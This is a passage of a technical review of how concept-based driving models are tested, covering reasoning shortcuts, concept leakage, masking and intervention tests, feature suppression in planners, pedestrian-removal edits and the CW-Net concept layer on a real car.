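The confusion tables, which compare whole combinations of concepts on the training set, show collapse directly. For some actions, the model trained without concept labels predicted the same combination regardless of the true one. When the model was trained with concept labels, most of its predictions were close to the diagonal, where the true and predicted combinations agree. But neither the tables nor an average over 21 concepts shows whether the model confused pedestrians with red lights, the standard example in this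 literature.

The exception was turning left, whose concepts collapsed even with concept labels. Marconato and colleagues attribute this to poor annotation, since many clips with the left action have a 0 for every concept that would permit it. At most a quarter of the clips with the left action can satisfy the left-turn rule, so a model that predicted every concept label correctly would get the action wrong in at least three quarters of them. The poor annotation probably explains part of the drop in action scores when concept labels are added, so the drop isn't solely a result of improving the concepts.

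*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* repeated the basic experiment in 2024, with similar scores of 72% for actions and 34% for concepts. It also measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The error for all the concepts together was 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model was nearly certain of concepts that were mostly wrong.

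### Synthetic streets and a changed rule

BDD-OIA is a fixed set of recordings, so a tester can't get more scenes with a pedestrian and a green light. rsbench therefore includes SDD-OIA, a synthetic replacement with the same actions and concepts. Its generator picks an action, picks concepts that lead to that action, and renders a 3D traffic scene that shows them. The concept labels are correct by construction, and the tester controls which combinations appear in training.

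The benchmark's developers trained five models on SDD-OIA, each with ten random seeds. They then tested the models under the ambulance rule, which lets the vehicle cross red lights in an emergency. The table gives mean F1 and collapse:

| Model | Actions | Concepts | Collapse | Actions under the ambulance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
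| Concept bottleneck | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

Logic Tensor Networks also use a given rule, but they replace true and false with degrees of truth. The concept bottleneck received labels for nine important concepts in about 700 examples. Neither the ordinary network nor CLIP, a pretrained vision-language model, has a concept layer, so the developers extracted concepts from their internal activity with a separate method, TCAV, which adds its own noise.

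Every model does worse under the new rule. The ordinary network falls furthest, from the best action score to nearly the worst, although its scores vary widely between seeds. The two rule-based models lose 18 and 10 points. Their collapse scores are above 0.8, which shows that they had merged most of the combinations.

But the concept scores don't predict which model chooses actions best under the new rule. The concept bottleneck has the highest concept score and the lowest action score, and the reverse is true of CLIP. The benchmark's developers think that the bottleneck's last layer, a simple weighted sum, can't express the traffic rules. That would limit its action score under either rule, however good its concepts were. CLIP's concept score may be too low because of how its concepts were extracted. The comparison is clearest for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, where a tester can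 replace the written rule without changing the concept network.

rsbench also has a program, countrss, that counts shortcuts before anyone trains a model. It turns the rule and the training combinations into a logical formula and counts the solutions. It considers a narrower family of maps than the count of 27, so its numbers are smaller. For the rule "all three bits are 1", with every combination in the data, it finds 6 maps, which matches the six ways of giving three names to three things. For "an odd number of bits are 1", it finds 24, and with only one training example this rises to 192. The program works for every task in the suite except BDD-OIA.

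### What the remedies rule out

Each remedy adds a condition that the map from true to predicted concepts has to satisfy. The effect on the 27 maps of the stop rule follows from the formulas in the 2023 paper:

| What the developer adds | Maps that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| A requirement that the image can be rebuilt from the concepts | 6 |
| Labels for "red light" in every frame | 4 |
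| A second task, "stop only for pedestrians" | 4 |
| A separate input for each concept | 1 |
| Labels for both concepts in every frame | 1 |

Labelling one concept also helps with the other. If the "red light" unit has to output 0 when there is only a pedestrian, the car can stop only if the "pedestrian" unit outputs 1. The "pedestrian" unit can then be wrong only in frames with a red light, where its value doesn't affect the action. On BDD-OIA, concept labels were the most effective remedy tested, although Marconato and colleagues labelled all 21 concepts rather than just one.

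The second task forces the network to distinguish a red light on its own from the two scenes with a pedestrian, but the network may still fail to report the light when a pedestrian is also there. The best evidence that adding tasks helps comes from Marconato and colleagues, who trained models on images of handwritten digits to predict the sum of two digits, their product, or both. DeepProbLog's concept F1 was 0% with only the sum, 37.6% with only the product, and 99.8% with both. To add a task in driving, a developer would need another decision that depends on the same concepts, along with the correct answers for that decision.

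In two of the 2023 tests in which every combination occurred in training, separate inputs reduced the share of well-fitting models that had learned a shortcut from between 83% and 100% to zero. In another test, the training data had only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and concept F1 stayed below 1% for all three systems even with separate inputs. Driving data is also incomplete, and some concepts don't belong to a single object. "Road is clear", for example, depends on everything in front of the car.

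Requiring the network to rebuild the image prevents it from merging two scenes, but the network can still swap the names of concepts. In the test with 16 pairs, this remedy alone did not help. When Marconato and colleagues combined it with some concept labels and the term that favours even use of concept values, concept F1 rose to 96% for DeepProbLog and 98% for Logic Tensor Networks, but reached only 47% for Semantic Loss. They conclude that no general recipe exists, and the 2026 overview still lists finding a remedy that needs little annotation as an open problem.

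### Making the model doubt its concepts

BEARS leaves the shortcuts in place and tries to make the model less certain of the concepts they affect. To see why an ordinary model is so certain, let r and q be its probabilities for "red light" and "pedestrian". DeepProbLog treats them as independent, so

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − q)

If the model outputs 0.5 for both r and q, the probability of stopping is 0.75. The loss falls as this probability approaches 1, which requires r or q to approach 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty about one cause, even though the action label gives no information about which one it is.

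BEARS trains several concept networks one after another, rewarding each for predicting the right actions and for predicting different concepts from the earlier networks. One network may predict a red light whenever the car should stop, while another predicts a pedestrian. Both give stopping a probability of 1, so the average is also 1, but the averaged probability of each concept is 0.5. This disagreement is a sign that a user should not trust these two concepts.

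On BDD-OIA, this method reduced the calibration error for all the concepts together from 0.84 to 0.58. For the concepts behind driving on and stopping, scored as a group, the error fell from 0.75 to 0.14. Better calibration brings the model's confidence closer to how often it is right, but doesn't necessarily mean that it recognises more pedestrians. The method also can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share. Training time grows in proportion to the number of networks, which was 5 to 10 in the experiments.

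This uncertainty can also show a developer which objects to label first. In a test with simple coloured shapes, choosing labels this way raised concept accuracy above 90% after 50 requests. Accuracy levelled off at about 75% when labels were chosen at random or by an ordinary model's uncertainty. Nobody has shown the same saving for driving scenes, where labels cost more.

### When the model learns the rule as well

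Most concept bottleneck models learn the rule f from data, which makes more shortcuts possible. For the two-concept crossing, 216 pairs of a concept map and a rule always give the correct action. Eight of these are harmless because they only swap the two concepts or reverse what 0 and 1 mean, and the learned rule undoes the change. The other 208 are shortcuts, compared with 26 when the rule is given.

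Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call these joint reasoning shortcuts. One of their digit tasks has 64 shortcuts when the rule is given and about 100,000 when the model has to learn it. They also prove that, under the two earlier assumptions and two new conditions, any model that fits the action labels as well as possible has the intended concepts and rule, up to the harmless changes. The first new condition is that no joint shortcut exists among the maps and rules that give definite answers. The second is that the model can't become more certain of an action by spreading probability over concept combinations that lead to different actions. The proof also assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. The crossing fails the first new condition because it has 208 such shortcuts.

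The experiments used digits and simple rendered objects. In one task, models had to decide whether the sum of two digits was odd. Training included every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A bottleneck model trained without concept labels scored 0.99 on the familiar kinds of pairs and 0.01 on the missing kind. It could fit the training data by subtracting the second digit's parity (0 for even, 1 for odd) from the first's. This gives the correct answer, 0 or 1, for every training pair, but −1 for the missing pairs.

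Even with labels for every concept, the model scored only 0.40 on the missing kind, because the concept labels didn't determine the rule there. Training the rule directly on correct concepts raised the score to 0.97, but only when combined with concept labels. A driving team that has labelled its concepts therefore still has to check what f does with concept combinations that are rare in its recordings.

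### What action labels cannot reveal

If a model labels every red light as a pedestrian and every pedestrian as a red light, the stop rule still gives the correct action in every scene. As long as the rule stays the same, testing the model's actions won't reveal the swap, even with a larger test set, in a new city or on real roads. The model's confidence in its actions won't reveal it either. In the BEARS digit experiments, ordinary models had calibration errors of only 0.01 to 0.02 for their final answers, but about 0.7 for their concepts.

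A tester without concept labels can still look for warning signs. If a model never predicts a pedestrian in thousands of city frames, the concept has almost certainly collapsed. Disagreement between several trained networks is another sign. But a model can pass both checks with two concepts swapped, because a swap causes no collapse and several networks can make the same one. Changing the rule, as in the ambulance test, exposes the swap. However, someone has to work out the correct actions under the new rule, which requires knowing whether each frame contains a pedestrian, a red light or both.

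A few frames with concept labels are enough to find gross errors if each frame contains only one of the two causes. Given twenty frames with only a pedestrian, either model from the thousand stops would get the concepts wrong in every one. If a unit detects the pedestrian in all twenty, its miss rate in such frames is probably below 14%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. The tester also needs frames with only a red light, to check that the "pedestrian" unit stays off.

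## Testing what a concept carries and whether the decision depends on it

A "pedestrian" unit can agree with its label in every frame and still give the rest of the model information about something else. In this invented test set of 1,000 frames, the unit's value also depends on the type of road:

| Scene | Frames | Value of the "pedestrian" unit | Frames in which the car slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
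| Pedestrian ahead | 200 | 0.9 | 200 |
| No pedestrian, residential street | 400 | 0.3 | 300 |
| No pedestrian, main road | 400 | 0.1 | 40 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the unit has perfect precision and recall. But the second part of the model, f, receives the graded value and can slow the car whenever this value is above 0.2. It then outputs the right action in 200 + 300 + 360 = 860 frames. If f received only whether a pedestrian was ahead, it could be right in at most 660. The other 200 correct decisions depend on the type of road, which f can infer from the value of the unit named "pedestrian". In a model that also receives the car's speed, the value could vary with speed in the same way.

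This is leakage, and joint training can reward it. Suppose the unit's value was 0.1 in all 800 frames without a pedestrian. Raising it to 0.3 on residential streets adds 0.13 per frame to the concept loss, averaged over the 800 frames. But f can then predict the action better, which lowers the action loss by 0.24 per frame. The leak therefore reduces the total loss for any concept weight λ below about 1.9. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 0.01 for their bird photographs.

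### Replacing graded values with yes or no

The simplest test for leakage is to round each concept value to 0 or 1 before f receives it. In the example, f then gets the same 0 for both kinds of road, and the number of correct actions falls from 860 to 660.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* found an early sign of the problem in models with only one concept. It compared models that graded arthritis in knee x-rays with an "oracle", which predicts the grade from the true value of the same concept. For one of the ten concepts, the oracle had an error of 0.80 and the jointly trained model an error of only 0.44. With all ten concepts, the joint model's error was 0.42, so one unit carried nearly as much useful information as ten. Models with separately trained parts stayed close to the oracle for that concept, with errors of 0.75 and 0.79. The paper therefore suggested that independent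 training might be the only way to get concepts that work as intended.

But leakage doesn't require joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used images of handwritten digits with every 4 and 5 left out. They trained two units, "is a 4" and "is a 5", without reference to any later task. A second network then used only the two units' values to tell odd digits from even ones. The correct value of both concepts was always "no", so the network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. It did better because the units' values were graded, and a graded value depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no. A driving model's "pedestrian" unit could likewise have a slightly higher value on an empty pavement than on an empty motorway, even if its training never involved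 the driving decision.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding as a remedy on artificial data whose concepts were irrelevant to the answer. A model with graded concept values still reached high accuracy. Rounding those values lowered accuracy to about 50%, as it should when the concepts are irrelevant.

Rounding also removes information that f can legitimately use. If a van half hides a pedestrian, a value of 0.45 reasonably expresses doubt and is a good reason to slow down, but rounding turns it into 0, which expresses no doubt. A fall in performance after rounding is therefore not all due to leakage. The 2022 paper deals with this by running the concept network several times with random parts switched off, rounding each result and averaging the decisions. On datasets with ambiguous concepts, this recovered some of the accuracy lost to rounding.

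Yes-or-no values can leak information too. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digit images. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns that information can pass through irrelevant concepts. In driving, a "solid line on the left" unit might fire wrongly on residential streets and so give f information about the type of road. Unlike leakage through graded values, these false positives would lower the unit's precision.

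### Measuring the information that labels don't explain

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that graded values add about the outcome when the yes-or-no values are already known:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the action, ĉ is the graded value and c is the yes-or-no value. H is the remaining uncertainty about the action in bits, which is 1 for an even chance between two actions and 0 for certainty. In the example, the uncertainty is 0.787 bits for someone who knows only whether a pedestrian is ahead and 0.512 bits for someone who also knows the graded value, so the leakage is 0.275 bits. Knowing whether a pedestrian is ahead removes only 0.208 bits of uncertainty, so the unit carries more information about the action through leakage than through the concept it is named after.

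Real recordings have too many combinations of values to count like this. A tester can instead train one classifier to predict the action from the concept labels and another to predict it from both the labels and the graded values. If the second does better on unseen drives, the difference estimates the leakage. The estimate depends on the classifier, because a weak one can miss a leak that f uses. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, compared classifiers on artificial data with known leakage and found that XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. They left tests on real-world data to future work.

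Two other measures compare the predicted concepts with the true ones. Concept-task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the outcome than its true value does. Interconcept leakage applies the same comparison to a pair of concepts: it is the information that their predicted values share, minus the information that their true values share. Because both measures are differences, they can hide a leak in an inaccurate unit. If the unit misses many pedestrians, it loses information about the action, and that loss can cancel out the extra information that leaks in.

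*Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both measures for four types of model, with one training run each. Concept-task leakage was 0.052 for a plain bottleneck, 0.098 for a model that represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number, and 0.108 for a probabilistic model. The fourth type, ECBM, scored 0.002, but it predicts the outcome from the image, not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore not evidence that the decision depends on the concepts.

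*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the outcome. It then compares how well the learned and true values predict that outcome, starting with the most weakly correlated concepts and gradually adding stronger ones. For the action "stop", a tester might begin with "solid line on the left". If the model's value for this concept predicts stopping much better than the label does, that value probably contains information about something other than the line.

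All these comparisons need accurate labels. If annotators overlooked some pedestrians, a unit that detects them will predict stops better than the labels do, and the measures will count its correct detections as leakage. BDD-OIA's relevance labels cause the same problem.

### Which part of the image a concept depends on

A tester with bounding boxes can find where a concept's extra information comes from, which leakage measures don't show, by covering one object at a time and seeing which concepts respond. The "red light" unit that really responds to brake lights might have a value of 0.95 in one frame. A grey patch over the traffic light might leave it at 0.94, while a patch over the brake lights of the car ahead lowers it to 0.10. For a correct unit, covering the traffic light should cause the large drop. ROAD is well suited to this test because it has boxes for both traffic lights and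 road users.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) uses two averages to measure whether a concept's value depends on the concept's own region of the image. Relevant masking is the mean change in the value when a patch covers that region. Irrelevant masking is the mean change when the patch covers another concept's region that doesn't overlap with the first. The paper also proposes two stricter tests. One searches for the alteration outside the concept's region that changes its value most, which may produce images unlike any real street. The other finds the largest difference between the concept's values in two images with the same label, so a single mislabelled frame in a driving dataset could determine the result.

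Raman and colleagues conclude that many concept-based models fail these tests, even when trained on data with no misleading correlations to exploit.

Earlier evidence came from heatmaps of the pixels that most influence a concept. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, the heatmap for a bird's "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the one for "leg colour" missed the leg. Independent training didn't fix this. The paper cautions that heatmap methods may be poorly suited to concepts. The labels may also be partly responsible, because the bird dataset gives every photograph of a species the same concept values. A unit can therefore get "wing pattern" right by recognising the species from any part of the bird. BDD-OIA may encourage a similar shortcut, since many of its reasons can be predicted from the general look of a street.

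Masking also has limits. The patch is an unusual object, so the tester should put one of the same size on an empty stretch of road and measure the change it causes there. Some concepts, such as "road is clear", have no region of their own to cover. A concept that depends only on the right region can still leak extra information. For example, a pedestrian's height in the image indicates how far away the pedestrian is.

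### When leakage may be useful

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) names an insufficient set of concepts as one of two causes of leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues had already shown a strong case of this in an artificial task where the answer depended on three independent concepts but the model had units for only two. A network given the true values of those two scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 is perfect, whereas the jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999 by encoding the third concept in the units for the other two.

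Adding an unlabelled third unit didn't reliably solve the problem, because that unit often didn't come to represent the missing concept. CBM-AUC's nine unlabelled units may have the same problem, but only a leakage test could show this.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary when concepts are missing. It calls leakage "benign" if the model keeps the useful information that the concepts lack and holds the information about each concept in a part that a person can edit separately. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that measures the error in the decision after every concept has been set to its true value.

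He tested the idea on bird photographs with only 22 labelled concepts. A model with 500 extra unlabelled units identified 73% of the birds correctly, compared with 48% for a bottleneck with little leakage, and its concept scores were almost the same. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, compared with 4.5 for two low-leakage models that differed only in their random starting values.

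This is good evidence that the larger model uses the named concepts in much the same way. But the gain of 25 percentage points comes from information outside those concepts, so a list of them can't fully explain the decisions. In a car, that information might be a police officer's gesture or an accidental feature of the streets in the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate safety concern and doesn't try to rule them out. A driving team could reasonably accept some leakage to get better decisions, but it could no longer claim that the concepts alone determine what the car does.

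### Replacing predicted concepts with annotated ones

A tester can find out whether the decision depends on the concepts by replacing the predicted values with the annotated ones and scoring the actions again. If the model missed a pedestrian and drove on, changing "pedestrian" from 0 to 1 should make it stop. The tester usually replaces one concept, then more, and plots the action score against the number of concepts replaced.

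Better decisions show that f responds sensibly to correct concepts. If the decisions don't improve, there are several possible reasons:

| Possible reason | How to check |
|---|---|
| The predicted concepts were already right | Count how many yes-or-no values the replacement changed |
| f ignores the concept | Set it to 0 and then to 1 in the same frame, and compare the action scores |
| Another unit carries the same information | Change both units together |
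| The replacement erased leaked information | Look for worse decisions in frames where the rounded value was already right |
| The concept labels are wrong | Have a reviewer examine the frames where the decision got worse |
| The labelled concepts don't determine the action | Train a new f on the labels and see how well it does |

Replacing predicted concepts with the correct labels can make decisions worse. In the example with two types of road, every predicted concept is on the correct side of the cut-off. Replacing 0.3 and 0.1 with the correct label, 0, removes the difference between the roads, and the share of correct actions falls from 86% to 66%. The last row of the table applies to "turn left" in BDD-OIA, where most clips with that action lack a reason that permits it.

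Havasi and colleagues reported that leakage harms interventions, and Espinosa Zarlenga found that whether it does depends on the model's design and training. On the bird dataset with 22 concepts, some leaky models did not improve when he corrected their concepts. When he gave his additional training term a large weight, the same kinds of model improved as he corrected more concepts.

He also applied the term to an ordinary network with no concept loss, choosing 22 of its internal units and setting them to the true concept values during training. The network learned to respond correctly when he set those units by hand. When he didn't set them, the units distinguished the presence of a concept from its absence with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model can therefore respond well to corrections even if its own concept values are much less accurate.

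### Suppressing features inside two planners

Sparse autoencoder features have no annotated values to replace them with, but a tester can set a feature to zero or to its average. Motzkus and Bernhard did both in *Driving the Wrong Way*, which examines GTRS and iPad, two planners that score candidate trajectories and pick the best. GTRS has a separate output for each part of the score, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights, while iPad focuses on one overall score. The data came from NAVSIM, a benchmark that evaluates planned trajectories on recorded driving.

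The autoencoder, with 256 features and at most 64 active at once, reproduced 99.5% of the variance in GTRS's last layer before scoring. Inserting it still lowered the planner's overall driving score from 0.524 to 0.497, so the remaining 0.5% contained information the planner used.

To name the features, they grouped those that were active in similar scenes and looked at the strongest examples in each group. One group responded to a vehicle ahead, and its features differed by the vehicle's distance, type and colour. They also made heatmaps for single features and removed inputs to see which features changed. Removing the rear-camera input from iPad changed none of the features, which suggests that the planner had learned not to use it.

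The numerical checks on the features used the car's own recorded speed, acceleration and route command. Motzkus and Bernhard found the feature that correlated most strongly with each quantity, and these correlations averaged 0.85. They also trained simple classifiers and regressions to predict the quantities from all the features, holding out entire drives and subtracting a penalty if the features identified individual scenarios. The combined score was 0.91.

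These results show that the features preserve information about the car's own motion, which the planner already receives as an input, but not that a feature named "car ahead" is active when there is a car ahead. Motzkus and Bernhard didn't compare the feature names with object labels. NAVSIM's recordings come from nuPlan, though, and a tester could use nuPlan's object tracks to calculate the feature's precision and recall on new drives.

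Motzkus and Bernhard then measured how each promising feature affected GTRS's outputs by replacing the feature's value with its average over the dataset and recording how much each output changed. The "car ahead" features affected every output. Their influence on the collision outputs grew when the candidate trajectory was likely to hit the vehicle, as it should. Feature 58 was among the features that unexpectedly affected the traffic-light output, which Motzkus and Bernhard attribute to close vehicles and traffic lights often appearing together.

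That is plausible, but the name may be incomplete. Feature 58 could respond to red lights as well as to cars, and nobody would notice this from its strongest examples if most of them showed both. nuPlan's light states could help settle this. If the feature is as active behind a car at a green light as at a red one, and still changes the traffic-light output, then Motzkus and Bernhard's explanation is probably right. The measurement is also narrow, since it used the ten strongest scenes for each feature and recorded the size of the effect but not its direction.

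Finally, they set three features of GTRS to zero in every scene. They chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several outputs, and features 59 and 71 because both were closely related to 177.

| Score on NAVSIM | Autoencoder unchanged | Three features at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
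| Safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The changes are large enough to show that the planner's choices depend on these features, and the new overall score is higher than the original planner's 0.524. However, the car makes less progress, which gives it fewer chances to hit something or leave the road. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the new behaviour as more conservative.

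It's less clear that they removed a specific mistaken concept. They don't say what the three features mean and report no comparison with suppressing three random features. Changing only the size of the standard autoencoder varied the overall score from 0.418 to 0.552, a larger difference than the gain from suppression. They also didn't suppress feature 58 to see whether the planner's behaviour at traffic lights changed, and report no suppression results for iPad.

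### Removing the pedestrian from the scene

Editing the recorded scene tests the whole chain from image to decision, even in a model with no named concepts. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six driving models this way. Three were planners from one family (LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2), and three combined a vision-language model with driving (SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5). Each model planned the next 2.5 seconds from an original frame with a pedestrian in it, and again from a copy with the pedestrian removed.

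Yang and colleagues made the copy by projecting the pedestrian's three-dimensional box into the camera image, outlining the person inside it and filling the outline with an artificial background. For the one model that also uses laser data, they deleted the laser points in the box. In a separate copy, they kept the pedestrian but darkened and tinted the image to resemble night. This should have little effect on the correct plan, so the night copy shows how far a model's plan moves for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian.

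The main test used 246 scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. In most of them the recorded car was standing still, so a model had little to avoid. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated each scene with the input speed set to 4 and 8 m/s. With six models and three speeds, including the recorded speed, this gave 4,428 cases. In 787 of these, the path planned without the pedestrian would have passed within 1 m of the person, after allowing for the widths of the car and the person.

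They counted a response as genuine avoidance if seeing the pedestrian moved the plan by at least 0.5 m on average *and* increased the average distance to the pedestrian by at least 0.5 m. Only 15 of the 787 cases (1.9%) qualified. The required movement is small, since very gentle braking, an extra 0.5 m/s² from the start, would shift the plan by about 0.5 m. A lower threshold would probably not change the overall result, because the median change in distance to the pedestrian was at most 0.03 m for every model.

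Some plans did move, but often in the wrong direction. Of 121 cases where a plan moved, the distance to the pedestrian increased in 43 and decreased in 42. SimLingo's plans moved towards the pedestrian more often than away. It learned to drive in a simulator, so the switch to real images may explain part of its poor result.

On 236 nuScenes frames from Boston and Singapore, Yang and colleagues measured how much safer a plan became when the pedestrian was visible, on a scale from −1 to 1. The models scored between 0.00 and 0.10, compared with 0.57 for the human driver's recorded path. Removing the pedestrian moved the plans less than half as far as the night-style edit did. Whether a plan hit the pedestrian depended mainly on how far the model planned to drive. DiffusionDrive usually planned to cover only half the distance that the human driver did, and at 8 m/s its plans hit the pedestrian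 in 7.6% of cases with the pedestrian visible and 9.2% with the pedestrian removed. SimLingo planned to cover more than twice the human distance, and the corresponding rates were 40.5% and 36.6%.

To test which results would hold elsewhere, the researchers made seven predictions from the Boston frames before analysing the Singapore ones. Four held, including the stronger effect of the lighting edit and the order of the models by planned distance. The exact values were less stable, and only 60% fell within the Boston confidence intervals.

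The test is open-loop, so the 1.9% figure doesn't mean that these models would hit 98% of the pedestrians in their way. A model that replans several times a second on the road might brake later, when the pedestrian is closer. Changing the input speed may also create a contradiction, because models that use several past frames could receive images from a stationary car together with a speed of 8 m/s. The result was similar at the recorded speeds, with one genuine avoidance in 53 cases, but one success is too few to estimate a rate.

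Imperfect edits can distort the result in either direction. An independent detector still found a pedestrian in 8.5% of the edited images. If a driving model also responded to these traces, the comparison would understate the pedestrian's effect. The artificial background can also change the plan by itself, which would overstate it. To measure this, Yang and colleagues pasted similar patches onto empty road, and the plans moved 5% to 17% as far as they did when a pedestrian was removed. The night-style edit isn't completely neutral either, since a careful driver may slow down in the dark. But three of the models planned to drive faster in the darkened images, DiffusionDrive by 37%.

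These edits show how much the plan depends on the pedestrian, but not whether the effect passes through the model's "pedestrian" concept. In a bottleneck model, a tester can check this by combining the edit with an intervention. Suppose removing the pedestrian lowers the "pedestrian" value from 0.9 to 0.1 and the car no longer stops. The tester then keeps the edited image but sets the value back to 0.9. If the car stops again, the "pedestrian" unit is enough to account for the change. If it still drives on, removing the pedestrian must also have changed other units that f uses.

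## A concept layer on a real car, from label scores to road tests

The concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net, is one of the few concept layers that a team has both scored against labels and run in a moving car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) first described it as a preprint, and *Nature* published the final version on 2 September 2026. In the preprint, the concepts match their labels poorly. Yet on the road, one of the lowest-scoring concepts led a safety driver to be more careful around a cyclist, and later analysis showed that the driver was right.

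Both results are possible because a concept value can be wrong in two ways. It can misdescribe the scene, as when "close to cyclist" is low while a cyclist is beside the car, or it can misdescribe what the planner's decision depends on. If the cyclist has no effect on the planner's decision, the low value accurately reflects that decision even though it misdescribes the scene. Labels can only reveal the first kind of error.

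### Two new layers on a frozen planner

Kenny and colleagues started from a planner that Motional had already trained. It turns sensor data into an internal summary of the surroundings, scores possible trajectories and outputs one for the car to follow. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes this planner as an earlier experimental version with competitive performance but notable gaps.

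The team froze this planner, so further training couldn't change it, and added two layers. The first, a concept layer, takes the planner's internal activity as input and outputs a probability for each concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". The second, a reward layer, uses these probabilities to score the possible trajectories. A display in the car also shows the probabilities.

Training the new layers uses two losses. The concept loss measures how far the concept values are from their labels, as in any bottleneck model. The imitation loss measures how far the new reward layer's decisions are from those of the original planner. At the crossing, the imitation loss is high if the original planner selects a trajectory that stops before the line and the new layer selects one that continues. Minimizing this loss also trains the new layer to copy the original planner's mistakes, which is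 reasonable when the aim is to explain that planner.

CW-Net freezes the planner, so the concept layer has access only to what the planner already represents. A low label score may therefore reveal something about the planner. In a jointly trained bottleneck, the network can learn to recognise pedestrians from the concept labels, so a low score may only mean that training went badly.

The imitation loss also strongly encourages leakage through the graded values, because the reward layer has to reproduce a large network's decisions from a short list of concepts. The value of "close to another vehicle" may therefore rise, and make the car brake, for a reason unrelated to other vehicles. Tomov writes that the final stage acts only on human-interpretable concepts, and MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* quotes Kenny calling the method "causally faithful".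 Both fairly describe how the layers connect, but they don't cover why a concept's value rises.

Tomov also reports that CW-Net's driving capability differed by less than 1% from that of leading driving algorithms. This is good evidence that the added layers don't make the car drive much worse overall, but weaker evidence that the wrapped planner makes the same decisions as the original. For example, if few test scenes contain a nearby cyclist, the two planners could behave differently in every such scene with almost no effect on the overall figure.

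### What the labels measured

A rule sets the label for "close to another vehicle" to 1 if another vehicle is within 3 metres. Some errors near this limit are to be expected even if the planner represents distance well.

According to MIT News, the training set had 130 million examples, each with several labelled concepts. The preprint's figures range from 70.5 million to 423 million. The highest is exactly six times the lowest, so part of the difference may come from how examples were counted. None of these figures measures how many separate cyclists or stopped vehicles the car encountered.

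The preprint reports these scores on the 5% of the data that the team held out from training:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.54 |
| Precision | 0.23 |
| Recall | 0.77 |
| F1 | 0.31 |
| F1 for "slow" | 0.82 |
| F1 for "cyclist" | about 0 |

The first four figures are probably averages over the concepts, since a single concept with this precision and recall would have an F1 of 0.35. It still helps to work out what such a concept would look like. In 1,000 frames, the only counts that fit the accuracy, precision and recall are roughly these:

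| | Label: present | Label: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Concept layer flags it | 126 | 423 |
| Concept layer doesn't flag it | 38 | 413 |

The layer flags this concept in 549 frames, but the label is 1 in only 164. Answering "no" every time would be right in 84% of frames, far more than the layer's 54%. Answering "yes" every time would give an F1 of 0.28, not much below the layer's 0.35. The table is only a rough guide because real concepts differ from this average one, but it shows that the layer detects most true cases by raising many false alarms.

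A higher cut-off would probably improve precision. The cut-off matters less in the car because the driver sees probabilities, but the driver then has to decide whether 0.6 is high for that concept.

"Slow" is much easier than the others because it describes the car's own motion, which a planner needs in order to plan. Its high score shows that the method can read a concept the planner represents clearly, but not how well the layer recognises other road users.

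An F1 near zero for "cyclist" could mean that the unit almost never fires, or that it fires so often in frames without cyclists that correct detections are a tiny fraction of the total. A driver would see a low value in the first case and frequent false alarms in the second. The value was low on the road, which fits the first case.

These scores come from the preprint, and those in the published *Nature* paper may differ. The published paper's supplementary validation results also show errors in concept classification, according to The Rundown's newsletter report *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

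### Stopping near parked cars

The car repeatedly stopped near a passenger pick-up area for no obvious reason. The display showed a raised value for "close to another vehicle", according to the Czech news article *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu* (volny.centrum.cz). When the driver moved the car relative to the parked cars, the value fell and the car drove on.

Someone could have labelled whether the concept was true of the scene by measuring whether a parked car was within 3 metres. Moving the car added evidence about behaviour, because the concept value and the stopping changed together, as they should if closeness to the parked cars caused the stopping.

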